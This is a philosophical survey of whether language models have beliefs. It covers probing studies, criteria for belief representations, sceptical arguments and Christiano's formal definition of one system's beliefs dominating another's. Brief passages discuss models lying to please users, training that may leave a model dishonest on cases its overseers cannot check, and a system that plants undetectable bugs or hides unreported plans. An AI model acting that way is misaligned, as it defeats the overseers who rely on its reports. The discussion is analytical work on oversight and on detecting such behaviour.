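Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, combines these accounts. He holds roughly that representations are internal states that correlate or correspond with the world in ways a system uses to perform a task, and that selection or learning explains why such systems exist. This view also deals with the rotated board, because the text "F5" produces the E5 state, whereas the corresponding move on the rotated board would be "C4".

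### Information that nothing uses

The list of moves determines the whole position, so the text "F5" already carries the full bit of information about the colour of the disc on E5, and no activation could carry more. Yet nobody would say that those two characters represent a black disc on E5. A probe could even read the colour correctly from a network that didn't represent it. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that extracts the moves from the activations and then applies the rules of Othello to work out the colour.

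*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a rock carries information, just as a thermometer or a watch does. Unlike a rock, a thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature, but perhaps only for the people who read it, since nothing in the thermometer itself responds to the height of the liquid. Similarly, an activation that no later part of the network responds to may have no representational function for the network, and it may not have an outside reader either. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory as well as about the streets. It represents the streets and not the ink, because drivers use the information about the streets to navigate.

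In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns this into something engineers can test. She divides the network at some layer, so that the earlier layers produce a pattern of activations and the later layers turn it into an output. The activations represent a property of the input if they meet three conditions, which she calls information, use and misrepresentation.

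The information condition requires the activations to carry information about the property. To test this, researchers train a probe on some of the inputs and see whether it also succeeds on others.

The use condition requires the network to use that information to perform its task. To test this, we blur the information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether performance drops. For the E5 state, we would make the colour of E5 unreadable while keeping the other 63 squares readable, and then check whether the network makes more illegal moves. This is hard to do because nobody knows how the upper layers decode the information. Harding therefore requires the change to make *every* plausible probe less certain.

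The misrepresentation condition is that the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong. Harding imagines a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in the network can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

Yetman accepts conditions close to information and use but drops the misrepresentation condition. Someone who aligns a perfect map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. So the correctness of a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself. This is a good objection to tying representation closely to success, but it gives no reason to drop the possibility of error for belief, since beliefs can be false.

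### From representing to believing

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models probably do represent the world, but they are much less sure that models believe anything. Even on Fodor's view, a belief has to play the right part in a larger system that includes desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs may be instability, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. If an internal state guides the output under one wording but not another, it is doubtful that the state plays the role of a belief. They suggest, however, that the outputs might vary while an underlying aim, such as pleasing the user, stays the same. The variation would then be evidence that the model is lying rather than that it has no beliefs.

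Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a finding by Lin and colleagues that Othello-GPT relies partly on thousands of separate rules of thumb, rather than a few general principles applied to the position. This complicates the Othello example, because the model may well represent the board and still do little with that representation that resembles reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists as research proceeds, because we can inspect every internal state of a model, which nobody can do with a person.

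In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) ask what a belief-like state in a model would have to do. They look inside the model partly because the betting tests used on people work badly on models, which can't collect money and may not care about it. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to rely on. That is less true now that, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, coding agents write, test and repair programs over many steps.

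They are looking for a state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses in deciding what to output. They propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** On subjects where the model ought to know the answers, the state should mostly mark true sentences as true and false ones as false, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

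We can test a state's accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A state that marked sentences as *accepted by most people* would get Paris and penguins right. It would differ from a truth-marking state on popular misconceptions, such as the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and on questions where most people later turn out to be wrong. A probe can also be accurate on one set of sentences but not on another. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well until Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

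**Coherence.** If the state gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.1. It should also give the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

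Herrmann and Levinstein also require the state to cover combinations of sentences, since a state can handle "not" perfectly and still be incoherent. A state that marked every true sentence as false and every false one as true would always give a sentence and its negation opposite marks. But it would mark "Paris is in France" as false and "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" as true, and no coherent believer accepts a conjunction while rejecting one of its parts. The E5 state also falls short of this requirement. As described, it covers only the disc on one square, not sentences like "E5 is black or F5 is white", so it isn't yet much like a belief, though it may represent the disc.

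Even perfect coherence isn't enough to make an internal state a belief. A model could have a state that marks what is true in a possible world exactly like ours, except that Kraków is the capital of Poland. That state would be completely coherent and accurate about nearly everything, yet it might be only the model's way of keeping track of a story.

**Uniformity** means that the same state, read in the same way, should mark truth whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. A state that recorded how familiar a sentence's wording was would not be a belief about any of these subjects, even if it could be read equally well on all of them.

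This criterion fits worst with other accounts of belief. Interpretationists don't require any particular internal state, let alone the same one for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and defend the criterion on practical grounds. We can only check a reading of the model's states where we already know the answer, but we most want readings on questions where we don't. If the state works the same way on every subject, we can test our way of reading it on questions about cities and then use it on questions about job applicants. They grant that a model might track truth by different means on different subjects, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

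They report weak evidence that current models are like this. Marks and Tegmark found that a model's activations can separate true from false differently even between statements about cities and their negations. But failing this criterion seems to be poor evidence that a model has no beliefs. The beliefs may only be hard to find, and what counts as uniform will change as methods of finding them improve.

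**Use.** The model has to use the state, in a way appropriate to belief, to produce its output. If we switch the state from marking claims as true to marking them as false, the model's performance should generally get worse. This is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. We know what effect to expect with grammar. If we change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become a more probable next word than "are". But true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, while leading to quite different outputs.

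Many states, such as the plural state or a goal, affect the output without being beliefs. A harder case is a state that marks sentences as *what this user would like to hear*, since it could affect every answer the model gives. The phrase "appropriate to belief" is meant to exclude such states, but it comes close to assuming what it should explain. Yetman suggests sharpening the criterion by requiring that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour, and that the behaviour concern what the state represents and persist under small changes in circumstances.

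The four criteria are more demanding together, but a state that marks what most people accept could still do well on all of them in a model that mostly repeats accepted opinion. We should then ask what else the model does with that state. Someone who trusts an encyclopaedia on everything still has beliefs, because she acts on what she reads. A system that used the state only to predict what people would write, and ignored it when deciding whether a bridge would hold, would have a representation of public opinion rather than beliefs about bridges.

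### Agents that keep their memories in English

Some AI systems literally contain sentences. Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents are language agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory, and a program records its observations in a file as English sentences. A language model rates how important each memory is, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The plan goes into the file too, and the agent acts on it.

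In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory. The sentences in the file meet Fodor's conditions, because they can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and we can predict its behaviour by reasoning from them as we would from a person's beliefs. The agents' inner language is English. Interpretationists should agree that the agents have beliefs and desires, because their behaviour makes sense given their goals. So should philosophers who define belief by the role that common sense gives it, since the designers built the files to play that role.

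The argument is attractive because we needn't first decide which theory of belief is right, but it has exceptions. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without conscious experience would be only a borderline believer. On the view that belief is whatever plays a certain role in the science of *human* cognition, the agents may have no beliefs, because they work so differently from us.

One could object that the sentences in the file mean something only because of how English speakers use them. A diary also contains true and false sentences that affect what its owner does, though it has no beliefs. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute the beliefs to the whole agent, in which the file serves as memory.

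A harder objection, which they raise themselves, concerns fiction. A novelist might give her characters detailed beliefs and desires, work out what each of them would do at every step, and write down the result. The characters' beliefs seem to play the same role in producing the story as the sentences in the file do in producing events in Smallville. So if the agents have beliefs, the characters seem to have them too, which is absurd.

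Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tentatively reply that a system has mental states only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's mental states about that behaviour. On this view, a marionette has no beliefs, however cleverly it moves, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. A novel's characters have no beliefs either, because the novelist's thoughts about what they do explain what they do.

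This reply may exclude the agents as well. A language model writes their plans by predicting what someone with a given backstory and memories would do next. If the model has mental states about what the agent will do, then by this test the agent is a marionette, unless the model is part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex. But a cortex serves one person, whereas the same language model wrote the plans for everyone in Smallville, much as a novelist plans what each character will do.

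## The case that language models have no beliefs

Interpretationists and representationalists both allow that a language model might have beliefs, and they study its behaviour or internal states to find out. Others think we already know enough about how these models work to say that they have no beliefs, or at least that the word "belief" doesn't suit them.

### Trained to predict text

Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a language model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". It will also follow "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". To us these are very different, because Armstrong really walked on the Moon, Frodo is a character in Tolkien's novels, and the nursery rhyme barely states anything. But the AI researcher Murray Shanahan points out in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022)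 that the network does the same thing each time, working out which words are likely to come next given the text people have written.

A believer needs some understanding of the difference between truth and falsehood, and Shanahan argues that the network has none. It processes sentences that state facts like any other sequences of words, although those sentences are special to us. The network may, in a sense, know that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is". He thinks it is a serious mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle" doesn't thereby know *that twinkle twinkle little*, which makes no sense. The weights may well contain information about Burundi, but so does Wikipedia, and nobody thinks Wikipedia literally believes anything.

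Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a network that does nothing but predict text might still keep track of what is true, because that helps it predict. They compare it to an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make money. Shanahan's claim that the network's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth doesn't follow from what the network outputs.

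His own examples help to show why. He jokes that there is no point looking for Frodo's descendants in Surrey. A network that predicted Surrey's parish registers well would have to give the surname Baggins a very low probability, so distinguishing Frodo from Armstrong would help it predict. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) adds that "predicting the next word" covers a huge range of tasks, including arithmetic, as in continuing "2 + 2 =", and logic, as in continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

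Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have beliefs. They cite work on evolution which found that tracking the truth isn't always an advantage, and that in some environments a creature does better not to learn from its surroundings. The pressure on a language model to track the truth probably varies by subject too. Many texts depend on which city is the capital of France, but hardly any depend on Kalai's birthday. And sometimes the best prediction of a text is a false statement, as in Williams's case of the Polish capital. So they regard the question as largely empirical.

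Levinstein and Herrmann also leave open whether the states that help a network predict text amount to a model of the world, which is part of Shanahan's worry. Someone predicting coin tosses might estimate the coin's bias, although she sees only heads and tails. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest finding out which hidden quantities like this a language model uses. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a small example of one.

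A cruder version of the argument is that a language model is *just* a next-word predictor. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare this to saying that a hundred-dollar bill can't be valuable because it's just dyed linen and cotton. For the argument to work, Grzankowski and colleagues say, explaining what the model does by prediction must compete with explaining it by belief, and prediction must be the better explanation. We don't usually think that explaining a person's action by her neurons rules out explaining it by what she believed. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why a sceptic would stop at prediction, since she could also say that the network only crunches numbers. Anyone who prefers "predicts words" to "crunches numbers" already accepts that a higher-level description can be correct.

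### Does training for correct answers make a difference?

In 2022, Shanahan considered the training that follows pretraining and thought it changed little. He imagined a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and the other half hates. After "Boris Frump is a", a network that has only been pretrained is equally likely to produce a compliment or an obscenity. If developers then train it on the ratings of people who prefer neutral answers, it will produce something like "a well-known politician". In his view, we are then asking the network which likely words the raters would approve of, which still isn't a question about Frump.

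This is a fair description of training on ratings, but it doesn't fit models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which developers rewarded for correct answers. To describe that network in Shanahan's way, we would have to say that we ask it which likely words give the right answer, and that description includes truth.

The change is limited, though. These rewards mainly cover subjects like mathematics and programming, and they depend on the answer, not on the state that produced it. A pocket calculator is also designed to give correct answers, and few people would say it has beliefs about numbers. Training for correct answers removes an objection to the claim that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have any. Shanahan himself says that the nature of the finished product matters more than the process that produced it. If he's right, no fact about training can settle the question by itself.

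### Words learned only from words

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus listening in on two English speakers who talk through an underwater cable. The octopus knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one speaker will reply to the other. But it has never seen the things they talk about, so if it were shown several objects, it couldn't pick out the one that a given word stands for. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, that is, from words without what they stand for. If they are right, a model trained only on text can't use "Paris" to talk about Paris, and it is hard to see how it could have beliefs about Paris either.

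The usual reply comes from the philosophy of language. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) describes a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Yet he couldn't tell the two men apart, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because of its history, which runs back through other speakers to people who knew Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody, because it would have no such history.

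Training text does have that history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think we should ask whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers who pass words on. They find the obvious reasons for excluding it weak. For example, using "elm" to refer to elms may require being ready to infer that an elm is a tree, but language models are good at learning such connections between words. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

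Even if a language model's words refer to things, that is little evidence that it has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a very simple program, which only copies long stretches of its training text, can produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to Shakespeare, because the copy inherits its reference from the original. Such a program obviously has no beliefs about Shakespeare. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller were asking a slightly different question, whether a system could *learn* what words mean from text. The octopus might produce words that refer without understanding them. Cappelen and Dever answer that being able to pick out the object is far too strict a test of understanding, since we can think and talk about Plato even though none of us could pick him out of a crowd.

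### Going to look

Shanahan has another argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of reference. He holds that a system has beliefs about our shared world only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Someone who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can consult a map, ask a friend or go there to check. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan 2024) gives the example of asking whether a pot is full of water. A person can walk over, look in and report back, which a simple chatbot can't do. In his view, the word "belief" originally applies to situations like this.

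He also explains there that he is asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats, and that he never meant to say machines can't have beliefs. He doesn't object to remarks like "my phone thinks we're in the car park", because they mislead nobody.

Cappelen and Dever reply that telling someone a fact gives them evidence. In their example, a user tells ChatGPT that a bag contains 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that he has drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT gives 99.9% as its confidence that the marble is red. When the user adds that the marble is small, it lowers the figure to 0%, which is the right update. People also get most of their beliefs about Mongolia, for example, from other people. But a person who doubts what she has heard can sometimes check it herself, while this chatbot can only ask for more testimony. Cappelen and Dever think more testimony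 is enough, since people too can only check their evidence against more evidence. This seems right as a reply to a general sceptic, though it gives less weight to the difference between one source and several than we do in ordinary life.

The argument has less force against models that process images or act. In 2022 Shanahan was still cautious about them, because a model that labels a picture "dog" might be responding to the kennel. In SayCan, a robot system he also discussed, a language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill. The model had no information about whether a sponge was nearby, and a separate part of the system checked what the robot could actually do. By 2024 he argued that "belief" needs fewer caveats with each ability a model gains, such as processing images, fetching web pages, running code or controlling a body.

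By that standard, coding agents do fairly well. An agent that runs its program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line has found something out and acted on it. The agent's world may consist mostly of files, but the files are real, and the agent can discover its mistakes by checking them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how memory, tools, images and action affect the cognitive status of these systems.

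### Must a believer be conscious?

Even if no language model is conscious, it doesn't follow that none has beliefs. That conclusion also requires the premise that only conscious beings can have beliefs.

The American philosopher John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that belief depends on consciousness. Beliefs and desires always present things in one way rather than another, so a man can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O, although they are the same stuff. Searle argued that facts about behaviour or brain cells can never determine which way a thing is presented, and that only a conscious point of view can. He held that even dispositional beliefs, like those of someone asleep, are beliefs only because they could become conscious. On this view, a network that could never think anything consciously would have no beliefs, even if its internal states did everything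 else that beliefs do.

One reply is that behaviour often does show the difference. A man who has never heard of H<sub>2</sub>O will reach for the glass labelled "water" and leave the one labelled "H<sub>2</sub>O". Searle could answer that facts seen from outside always leave some other interpretation open, as with the rotated Othello board. But consciousness may not rule out other interpretations either. For someone who can't tell elms from beeches, the experience of thinking "that's an elm" might be just like that of thinking "that's a beech", even though the two thoughts are about different trees.

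Grzankowski and colleagues hold that beliefs and desires demand much less of a system than conscious experience does, so we can attribute them on ordinary evidence while being more careful about consciousness. They accept that training undermines one sort of evidence for consciousness. A model that has learned from many human descriptions of pain can produce more of them whether or not it feels anything, so its training is plausibly a rival explanation to consciousness. Training is harder to treat as a rival explanation to belief when the model answers questions about Paris, because keeping track of facts about Paris may be part of how it produces the answers.

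Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book. They note that researchers study what animals believe and plan without first deciding which animals are conscious. That is a good reason not to wait for a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't refute Searle, who could say that those researchers are assuming their animals are conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that belief may require consciousness in addition to the right representations and dispositions. Schwitzgebel's view, that experience is part of the pattern of belief, lies between requiring consciousness and leaving it out.

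### Do mental terms mislead researchers?

One can also object to the vocabulary without denying that models have beliefs. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that the field relies too heavily on anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to things that aren't human. To measure this, they used a program that hides a word such as "model" in a sentence and calculates whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". They ran it on 158,847 summaries of computer science papers. The share of summaries with at least one sentence where a human pronoun fitted better rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

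The counts show only that such language is common. To argue that it does harm, Ibrahim and Cheng rely on particular cases. If researchers call a model's flattery "sycophancy", they may try remedies that suit a person, such as prompts about independence. If they call a false output "deception", they may assume an intention and a lasting trait when the output depended on one prompt. Ibrahim and Cheng would prefer that researchers also examine the training data, or treat the output as a kind of role play.

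Their best example is work by McCoy and colleagues, who argued that because training rewards next-word prediction, we should test whether models do worse on tasks and wordings that are rare in text. They found such failures even in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Someone who thought of the model as a person who had learned the task would not have looked for them. The work is also a counterexample to Grzankowski and colleagues' complaint that people say "it just predicts the next word" only after the fact and never use it to predict what a model will do.

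Still, Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both approaches, and they credit human analogies with advances such as prompting models to reason step by step. Even literally true descriptions can mislead people if they lead them to expect models to be more like humans than they are. For an interpretationist, the usefulness of attributing beliefs to models bears directly on whether they have any. A critic would therefore have to show that attributing beliefs to models predicts their behaviour badly. Showing that some other description predicts it better isn't enough, since Nozick's Martians could predict our behaviour better by physics, and we still have beliefs.

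### Cappelen and Dever's case for full attribution

Cappelen and Dever start from what most critics think should be a conclusion. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, we can simply observe that it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires and plans.

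They offer this as an argument from evidence, not a theory of what belief is. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't change that. Similarly, they think the octopus and Block's machine, which looks up every reply, show only that good conversation *could* be misleading.

Grzankowski and colleagues don't think a model's mistakes are strong evidence that it has no beliefs. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. But people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two, although it was Noah's ark, and we don't conclude that they have no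 beliefs about the Bible.

The argument's weak point is its first step. Cappelen and Dever say that people are right well over 99% of the time about whether something has a mind, and that even ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly. But we built up that record by judging people, dogs, trees and refrigerators. Developers train language models to produce the kind of text that people write, so we would expect fluent conversation from them whether or not they had beliefs. That makes their fluency much weaker evidence of belief.

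One could also accept that a chatbot answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever object that its correct answers would then be an unexplained fluke. That doesn't follow, because a search engine reliably finds the capital of Spain and we can explain how without saying that it knows. An account of how the chatbot gets its answers right would settle whether it knows them. Cappelen and Dever don't think we need one, any more than we need to study a person's brain before saying what she believes.

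Their argument is more persuasive as a case about which assumption to start from. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical views contain assumptions about human beings. If so, a chatbot's failure to meet a traditional condition for belief may only show that it isn't human. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly recommend attributing beliefs by default until we find a specific reason not to.

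### Which denials could evidence overturn?

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these models to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That is only partly true of disputes about belief. Experiments could overturn Shanahan's claim that a network's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth by finding states that track truth across many subjects and that the network uses. His claim about chatbots depends on what a system can find out and how it responds, so it may already be false for some agents. Ibrahim and Cheng's claim could also be tested by comparing the research that each vocabulary leads to, but the result would mostly show how to study models.

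If someone says that only a creature that learned its language by living among other speakers can have beliefs, no experiment on a model could refute them, because that is part of what they mean by "belief". Whether the octopus's words refer depends mainly on which theory of reference is right. Whether any language model is conscious is a factual question, though a hard one, but the claim that only conscious beings can believe is about what belief is. Someone who accepts that claim and thinks that models aren't conscious can still take every experiment on models' "beliefs" seriously, but would have to interpret the results as about something like Schwitzgebel's belief\*.

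## The view that there are many reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs

Interpretationists, representationalists and sceptics define belief differently, and they can reach different verdicts on the same chatbot. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Paul Christiano considers every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs at once instead of choosing between these accounts. He says that different methods would ascribe different beliefs even to one particular person, and he doesn't claim that there is a single answer to what that person "really" believes.

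Christiano takes this view for a practical purpose: he wants to say when one question-answering system, A, understands everything that some other computation, C, understands. C could be a chess program, a trained network or the whole process of training one. If C has a plan that it doesn't report, A needs to know more than C reports. If we relied on a single theory of belief and it was wrong, A might match every belief the theory ascribed to C and still miss the plan. So Christiano requires A to do at least as well as any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to C.

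### Four ways to ascribe a belief

The simplest procedure is to ask C questions and treat its answers as its beliefs. It ascribes three beliefs about Kalai's birthday to DeepSeek-V3, one for each run. As Christiano says, the procedure fails for people who don't speak the language of the questions or aren't answering honestly.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that developers can't be sure training will remove dishonesty. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether code is correct using an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. It might learn to output its own best guess or whatever the engineer would conclude. These policies give the same answers throughout training and differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method depends only on behaviour and isn't biased towards any of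 several equally capable models, it may produce either policy.

Another procedure is to assume that C has a goal and work out which beliefs would make its choices rational. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its move that it believes Black will win a certain line of play, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn). This is close to what interpretationists do. But Christiano would also let us assume that the program is trying to play like a human, and infer from its moves what it believes about human players. An interpretationist would ask which description works better, while Christiano accepts both.

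We can also ask which fact C's output depends on. Suppose C outputs 1 when given 113327 and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. Then we might say that C knows 113327 is prime. But 113327 is necessarily prime, so it is unclear what "if that number had not been prime" describes. Christiano doesn't know whether anyone can make this precise. He cites Scott Garrabrant's *Knowledge is Freedom*, which proposes, roughly, that an agent knows a fact if it can make its actions depend on that fact. For example, an agent that could press a red button or a green one knows whether the sky is blue only if it could also press red if the sky is blue and green if it isn't. Garrabrant admits he is confused about the word "could".

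One way around the problem is to try C on other numbers, such as 113,325, which is divisible by 5. This tests for a general ability rather than a belief about one number. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that much of what we call knowledge is an ability like this, to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. But a question can belong to several families. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but very easy if it ends in 0, so whether someone knows that 432,150 is composite depends on whether they notice the 0.

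Finally, we can ascribe beliefs to a system as it behaves under particular conditions, or to one part of the system. A bilingual system that answers differently in Spanish and English could have two sets of beliefs, one for each language. If part of a program arranges data in memory efficiently, we could say it has beliefs about how the program will use the data.

### The procedure must not do the hard work

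Christiano has no exact definition of a reasonable procedure. His informal test is that the procedure itself mustn't do the hard work.

A program that outputs "yes" to every question will correctly say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Someone could make all its answers correct by first working out whether each conjecture is true, then asking about the conjecture if it is and about its negation if it isn't, but that person would have done all the mathematics. We can avoid crediting the program with knowledge by asking what its output depends on, because it would have said "yes" anyway. Garrabrant's definition does credit it with knowledge, since an agent with only one possible action counts as knowing everything, a result he calls weird.

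Aaronson's discussion of waterfalls suggests a sharper test. Some philosophers, including Searle, have argued that we could label the states of a waterfall so that it counts as playing chess. To choose a move using the waterfall, someone would have to translate the board into a state of the water at the top, then translate the state at the bottom back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that uses a waterfall could play equally well without it, with similar time and memory. He adds that a claim that two computations are equivalent is empty unless the translation between them uses methods too weak to solve either problem alone.

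We can apply this to beliefs by taking the system away and checking whether the ascription procedure still gets the right answers about as quickly. Goldstein and Levinstein's imaginary probe, which applies the rules of Othello to a list of moves, would fail this test because it needs only the moves, which it could get from the original text.

Christiano mentions a harder case, a program that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom, including those of two people, Alice and Bob. To ascribe to the program the belief that Alice is about to speak, someone would have to find her among the atoms, which would take a great deal of work. But they couldn't use that work to predict what she will do next without the simulation, so the ascription seems to pass. Christiano assumes, at least provisionally, that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the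 program.

He is not worried by silly ascriptions. If someone says that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God, A loses nothing by ignoring the ascription, because nothing the program does would make it accurate.

### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Christiano still has to say what it means for A to be better informed than C. He can't require A to be more accurate about everything. Suppose a die shows 3, and A knows that the number is odd while C knows nothing about it. A's degree of belief that the die shows 5 is 1/3 and C's is 1/6, so C is closer to the truth on that question even though A knows more.

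So he asks whose beliefs a third party would trust. From the standpoint of E, the beliefs E<sub>1</sub> dominate the beliefs E<sub>2</sub> if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every "nice" property Φ,

E[*X* | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)] = E[E<sub>1</sub>[*X*] | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)]

E stands for our own expectations, and E[*X*] is the value we expect *X* to have on average. A bounded quantity has fixed upper and lower limits. For example, if *X* is 1 when a piece of code has a bug and 0 when it doesn't, then E[*X*] is our degree of belief that there is a bug. E<sub>1</sub> stands for A's expectations, which we find by asking A, and E<sub>2</sub> stands for the expectations that some reasonable procedure ascribes to C. Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>) is information about E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, such as "A's degree of belief in a bug is between 0.7 and 0.9". "Nice"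 means, roughly, that the information is simple to state and doesn't require any number to be exact. The vertical bar means "given that".

The left side is the probability we would assign to a bug after learning Φ. The right side is the degree of belief we would then expect A to have. If A dominates C, the two are always equal.

For example, suppose that as far as we can tell the code is equally likely to be any of these 60 programs:

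| A's degree of belief in a bug | C's degree of belief in a bug | Programs | Programs with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 |

If we learn that A is at about 0.8 and C at about 0.4, the code must be one of 10 programs, of which 8 have bugs, so the left side and A's number are both 0.8. C's lower number makes no difference. If we learn only that C is at about 0.4, then 12 of the 30 remaining programs have bugs, so the left side is 0.4. We don't know A's number, but we expect it to be (10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2)/30, which is also 0.4. In every row, the share of programs with bugs equals A's number, so the sides agree whatever we learn about the two numbers, and A dominates C on this question.

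Suppose that C has planted some bugs that A can't detect. Of the 10 programs where A is at 0.2 and C at 0.6, 6 have bugs, and of the 20 where A is at 0.2 and C at 0.4, none do. A still looks reliable by itself, since 6 of the 30 programs it rates at 0.2 have bugs. But if we learn that A is at about 0.2 and C at about 0.6, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.2, so the beliefs we ascribed to C contain information that A's answers don't.

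A must dominate C's beliefs under every reasonable procedure for ascribing them. Christiano hopes to use systems like A to oversee other AI systems and to help check how a model would behave in the worst case.

A commenter pointed out that the definition's equation can fail even when A has made no mistake. If we toss a coin and see heads, we are certain of the result, while A, which hasn't seen the coin, assigns heads a probability of 0.5. Christiano accepts that the definition requires A to know every fact we know, and would like one without this requirement.

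The definition also depends on our judgement, so we may trust A when we shouldn't if we are badly informed. Christiano replies that people worry about AI because they expect something to go wrong, so a method that removed their reason to expect this would be valuable, even though things might still go wrong.

### Why he doesn't compare knowledge

Christiano says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he does not use the seemingly simpler requirement that A know everything C knows.

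Part of the difficulty, as Aaronson explains, is that most formal accounts of knowledge imply that people know everything that follows logically from what they know. Anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, but nobody knows this. Such an account would be useless to Christiano, who wants to compare systems that draw different conclusions from the same data.

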